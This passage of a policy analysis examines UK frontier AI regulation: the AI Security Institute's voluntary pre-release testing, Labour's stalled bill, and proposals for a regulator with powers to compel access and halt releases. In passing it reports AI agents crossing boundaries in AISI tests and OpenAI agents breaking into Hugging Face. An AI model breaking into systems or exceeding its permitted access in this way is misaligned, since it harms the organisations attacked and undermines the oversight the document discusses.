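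The AI Security Institute's count of tested systems includes downloadable models, which it could test without anyone's permission. The institute also presents its results as general trends and does not compare developers. Its totals therefore don't show which companies gave early access, how early they gave it, or whether any refused.

More recent work by the AI Security Institute (AISI) is better evidence of cooperation. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat AISI's small, weakly defended test network. AISI has also expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a new research agreement, though agreeing to joint research is not a promise to submit every new model for testing.

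Voluntary testing can produce useful warnings. In its trends report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI says it uses its access to support companies' decisions about safety, but the companies still make those decisions, an arrangement Davies and colleagues had objected to. AISI's record can't show whether a regulator with the power to block a release would use it, or whether a developer would comply. The voluntary system faces a harder test when a developer disagrees with AISI about what to do next.

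Access could also end for reasons outside the developer's control. In July 2026 researchers told MPs that the UK could not rely on access to the most advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). US export controls had temporarily forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The researchers were concerned with Britain's use of AI in general, but the same risk applies to testing. Parliament could not make an American company break American law, even by fining it for withholding a model from AISI. The researchers proposed that Britain develop advanced AI jointly with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, a far larger project than anything Davies had suggested for AISI.

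## What has happened to Labour's promised frontier AI bill, and what has Ada asked of it?

Labour has not introduced the bill. More than two years after the party won power, no UK law requires developers to let AISI test frontier models before release, and AISI has no power to block a release. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for such a law on 6 December 2026. Over the same period, Ada went from welcoming Labour's promise to calling for a dedicated regulator.

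### How the promise slipped

The Conservatives had moved towards binding rules first. In March 2023 Sunak's government called legislation on foundation models premature, but in February 2024 it said it would consider legal requirements for companies developing the most powerful systems. According to Computer Weekly, it thought voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced capabilities. But it wanted to wait until the time was right. The Commons science committee asked what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. The question was sensible, because without a trigger ministers could keep waiting however capable the models became.

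Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation for the "handful" of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government used the King's Speech on 17 July to set out the laws it planned to pass. It said only that it would "seek to establish" legislation, and it didn't list an AI bill.

Chambers' *UK AI bill loading considerations for general counsel*, a guide for company lawyers, describes an earlier version of Labour's planned bill that would have required companies to submit their models to AISI for evaluation. This would have met about half of what Davies, Strait and Birtwistle had asked for that May, because compulsory evaluation gives testers access to models but doesn't allow anyone to block a release.

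The law firm King & Spalding's *EU UK AI round up July 2025* noted reports of a delay to the bill. According to MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026*, Ada still thought a draft could appear in April or May 2026 if ministers began consulting in late October. No draft appeared, and the 2026 King's Speech didn't include a frontier AI bill.

Ministers did legislate on particular harms. In a written answer from February, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to new offences covering AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material. An offence like this works for a tool built for a criminal purpose, but does little about a general-purpose model whose developer never intended the harm.

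In October 2026 the government took a less conspicuous route, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Smith's article is commentary, and Parliament could still change the clause. If it passed unchanged, the government would gain, without a frontier AI bill, a version of the compulsory access Davies had wanted. But a discretionary power is weaker than a requirement to test every frontier model before release.

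### What Ada asked for

In a statement on the day of the 2024 King's Speech, Ada's director, Gaia Marcus, welcomed the commitment to binding regulation and asked for a bill "as soon as is practicable" (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024). Marcus argued that only "hard rules enshrined in law" would give companies a reason to comply and regulators the power to act.

Marcus also said that regulating the most advanced foundation models was urgent but "only the first step" towards a wider law. That law would cover sensitive uses such as live facial recognition by the police and AI in the workplace, put AISI on a statutory footing, and give people ways to find out how AI affects them and seek redress. Davies and Birtwistle had taken a similarly broad view of safety before the Bletchley summit. Ada was asking for much more than Labour had promised, since Labour's bill concerned only a few companies. A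 government short of parliamentary time could have passed that narrow bill quickly, but Ada's wider law would have involved most of Whitehall.

By August 2025 Ada was concentrating on what the bill should contain, and had set out five tests for the government to consider before consulting. According to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), the tests included who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know whether a system is safe to deploy, and what powers of intervention regulators would have. Ada wanted AI brought into line with industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals.

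These are good questions to ask of any bill, and a bill could easily fail to answer them well. If Parliament required every frontier developer to submit its models to AISI but let each company set its own threshold for unacceptable risk, the companies would still decide what counted as safe. The hardest question is how to know whether a system is safe, since Ada's own research had found that evaluations can reveal dangers but can't prove safety.

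Birtwistle gave evidence for Ada to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that October, according to the witness list in the committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee later called for a new oversight body "with teeth" and regulation of the entire AI supply chain. Ada had been asking for much the same, though Birtwistle was only one of several witnesses.

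Ada's most definite proposal, published on 13 July 2026, called for a dedicated UK regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identified harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), Ada complains that AISI has world-class technical staff but depends on companies' cooperation. Ada also objects that AISI's work has no connection to regulatory action, so nobody is responsible for making companies address the risks it finds.

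The powers are similar to those that Davies, Strait and Birtwistle proposed in May 2024, which also included compulsory access and a way to keep dangerous models off the market. The main change is that the 2026 report recommends creating a dedicated body to hold the powers, while the 2024 article proposed giving them to AISI and the existing sectoral regulators. Setting conditions for release is also more flexible than a choice between approving a model and blocking it. A regulator could, for instance, let a company launch a model for office work but require it to restrict the model's hacking abilities to vetted security firms.

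### Should AISI be the regulator?

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, argues that AISI would lose its independence if it became a regulator. The concern is reasonable. AISI's researchers can currently publish an alarming result without deciding what to do about it. If AISI also licensed models, warning about a model it had approved would mean admitting its own mistake, and companies could challenge its tests in court. Its staff might then choose tests that were easy to defend over tests likely to find something new.

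A regulator could also make companies less open, because they now share information with AISI that they might withhold from a body with the power to penalise them. Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the government creates a regulator, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin.

But AISI's present independence is also limited, because it can lose its access to a developer's models by annoying that developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release tests, and count similar organisations in ten other countries. They also warn that AISI's way of working is under threat because it relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

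Ada's separate regulator would avoid some of these problems, because AISI could remain a research body while another organisation took the decisions and defended them in court. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie also wants the government to enforce the safety commitments companies have already made. Ritchie argues that regulating models directly could reduce the burden on business, since one regulator could deal with a fault in a model's design before many others had to deal with its effects. This should appeal to ministers who worry about red tape.

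Britain already splits these jobs in aviation, where the Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. A similar split in AI wouldn't fully solve the problem of candour. If AISI discovered that an unreleased model could break into hospital networks, it would have to tell the regulator, or the gap that Ada complains about would remain. Companies would know this and might volunteer less. A legal right of access would guarantee a minimum level of access, but it probably couldn't secure the informal help that AISI gets now.

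A new regulator would also need enough expertise to question both the developers and AISI, and it would be recruiting from the same small pool of people as they do. Giving the powers to AISI would be quicker and keep the expertise in one place. Ada's version looks better in the long run, provided the government pays for two capable bodies.

### "Guardrails for growth"

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee backed much of the case for legal powers in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. Labour MP Liam Byrne chairs the committee, and seven of its eleven members are Labour MPs, so ministers can't easily dismiss the report as opposition politics. The committee had begun its inquiry only five weeks earlier. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first session, at which former OpenAI and Anthropic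 employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in UK policy and made recommendations on each. Several match Davies's concerns from 2024:

- AISI has no statutory right of access to models
- nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims
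- developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before release
- the government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment

The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, or that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. The committee thought the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable.

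The committee was less definite about a regulator. It stressed that AISI isn't one, but its summary doesn't name the body that should hold the new powers. It proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. A company would judge for itself whether its model was safe enough and answer for that judgement if things went wrong, whereas under pre-market approval a regulator would decide before the launch. The duty is easier to apply to models that change every few weeks, but it offers less protection against irreversible harm. That may be why the committee wanted it alongside targeted rules, including stronger safeguards for "irreversible release".

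The committee also went further than Davies and colleagues had in their 2024 article. It wanted controls on how companies train models and use them internally, and enforceable containment rules. The agent incidents during testing earlier in 2026 make this a sensible addition.

As the title suggests, the committee presented regulation as a way to help the economy. It used OECD estimates to calculate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to UK output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argued that this wouldn't happen unless people trusted the technology. The point about trust is plausible, but the figures don't show how much of the gain depends on having a regulator.

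### Why ministers are waiting

Narayan mainly argues that the voluntary system works. In August 2026, after AISI had documented agents crossing boundaries in its own tests, Narayan defended the system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records another parliamentary exchange that shows what ministers mean when they say the system works. Asked to give AISI the power to delay dangerous models, a minister replied that AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before launch and that the government had then advised companies on how to protect themselves. That work was useful and probably made British companies safer, but the reply didn't address the question of what would happen if a developer refused to wait.

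Ministers also say that most AI should be regulated where people use it. In the February answer, Narayan applied this to the "vast majority" of systems and promised action where evidence showed a need. In a debate the previous December, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025), the minister had stressed the need to balance growth with safety and to "remain adaptable". None of this is a reason to drop a bill aimed at a handful of companies, because Labour's manifesto had already singled out the small minority of systems for which regulating use might not be enough.

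On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents.

Narayan made a stranger argument at Labour's autumn conference, claiming that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities). Narayan said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so there was no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position", according to the journalist Evie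 Breese. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan also overlooked the purpose of the promised bill. British companies and hospitals use models trained in the United States, and British copyright law does little to make those models safe.

Reynolds's reason is much stronger. On 6 December the business secretary told the BBC that it would be a problem if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He thought no country could pass such a law alone, and that rules with nobody to regulate would be as bad as no rules. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle had taken the same risk seriously in 2024.

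The threat is real, but leaving the companies unregulated doesn't remove it. In June 2026 US export controls barred Anthropic from offering foreigners its two strongest models without a licence. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the controls ended on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time and lost access anyway. Researchers at Surrey recommend that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts.

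Reynolds also seems too pessimistic about the effects of a law. The EU has already imposed obligations on developers of general-purpose models, though its market is much larger than Britain's. Byrne argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds rejected even a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, which would burden developers much less than a power to block a model's release.

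Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government of Andy Burnham, who was prime minister by the autumn of 2026, will prioritise common international safeguards over a dedicated domestic law. It hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to secure them, according to the same report. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that countries must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI, which the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) describes as drawing "a line in the sand".

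There is a good case for international rules, since a dangerous model can do harm in Britain wherever its developer is based. But agreement in the G20 could take years, because it includes both the United States and China, and Reynolds described the AI race as largely a competition between them. Britain could legislate at home while it negotiates abroad, and Ritchie argues that regulating models would give it more influence internationally. In the week before Reynolds's interview, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for testing before release to become the norm.

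### Davies on Labour and the technology companies

Davies's own criticism of Labour was that it depended on the companies it might regulate. He and Eleanor Shearer, a researcher at the think tank Common Wealth, made this criticism in *Code Dependency*, an essay in the political journal Renewal. The journal's website dates the essay 30 June 2026, but they evidently wrote it in early 2025, because they discuss events of that January as recent and describe Labour as being in its first months in office.

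Most of the essay is about industrial policy. Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 aimed to expand computing infrastructure, spread AI through the economy and support British AI companies. Shearer and Davies welcomed the active role for the state but thought the plan ignored the market power of a few firms. They thought a leading British company might behave like an American one, or an American company might buy it, as Google had bought DeepMind. They wanted the government to ask for something in return for its support, such as ownership stakes or open access to companies' models and data.

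They wrote much less about oversight and didn't mention the frontier AI bill. They praised AISI for showing how quickly the public sector could build technical expertise, but warned that it risked becoming a provider of "free services (and free PR) to Big Tech" by concentrating on testing the leading developers' models. This sharpens the complaint in the 2024 article. If AISI finds a fault and the company decides what to do about it, taxpayers have paid for part of the company's product testing. But the warning understates the public benefit, because the government also used AISI's work on Mythos to help British organisations prepare.

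They also criticised Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, for saying that governments should show "a sense of humility" towards the technology giants, writing that humility "risks shading into deference". Reynolds's argument in December 2026 suggests they had identified a real weakness, because a government that builds its growth plans around a few foreign suppliers has more to lose by regulating them.

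Shearer and Davies suggested that Britain be a "fast follower", letting others pay for the newest models and then adopting what proved useful more cheaply. A hospital or council would then have less to fear from a threat to withhold the latest model. This approach would help national security much less. AISI found that two OpenAI models could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, and the people defending British networks need to study such models before attackers can use them.

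Personal ties between government and industry also grew closer. Shearer and Davies had read Labour's choice of Matt Clifford to lead the review behind the Action Plan as a sign of continuity with Sunak. By September 2026 Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the letter to Narayan. Clifford's new role doesn't show that Anthropic influenced the decision to delay the bill, and Anthropic's chief executive has publicly called for legislation on frontier developers in the United States.
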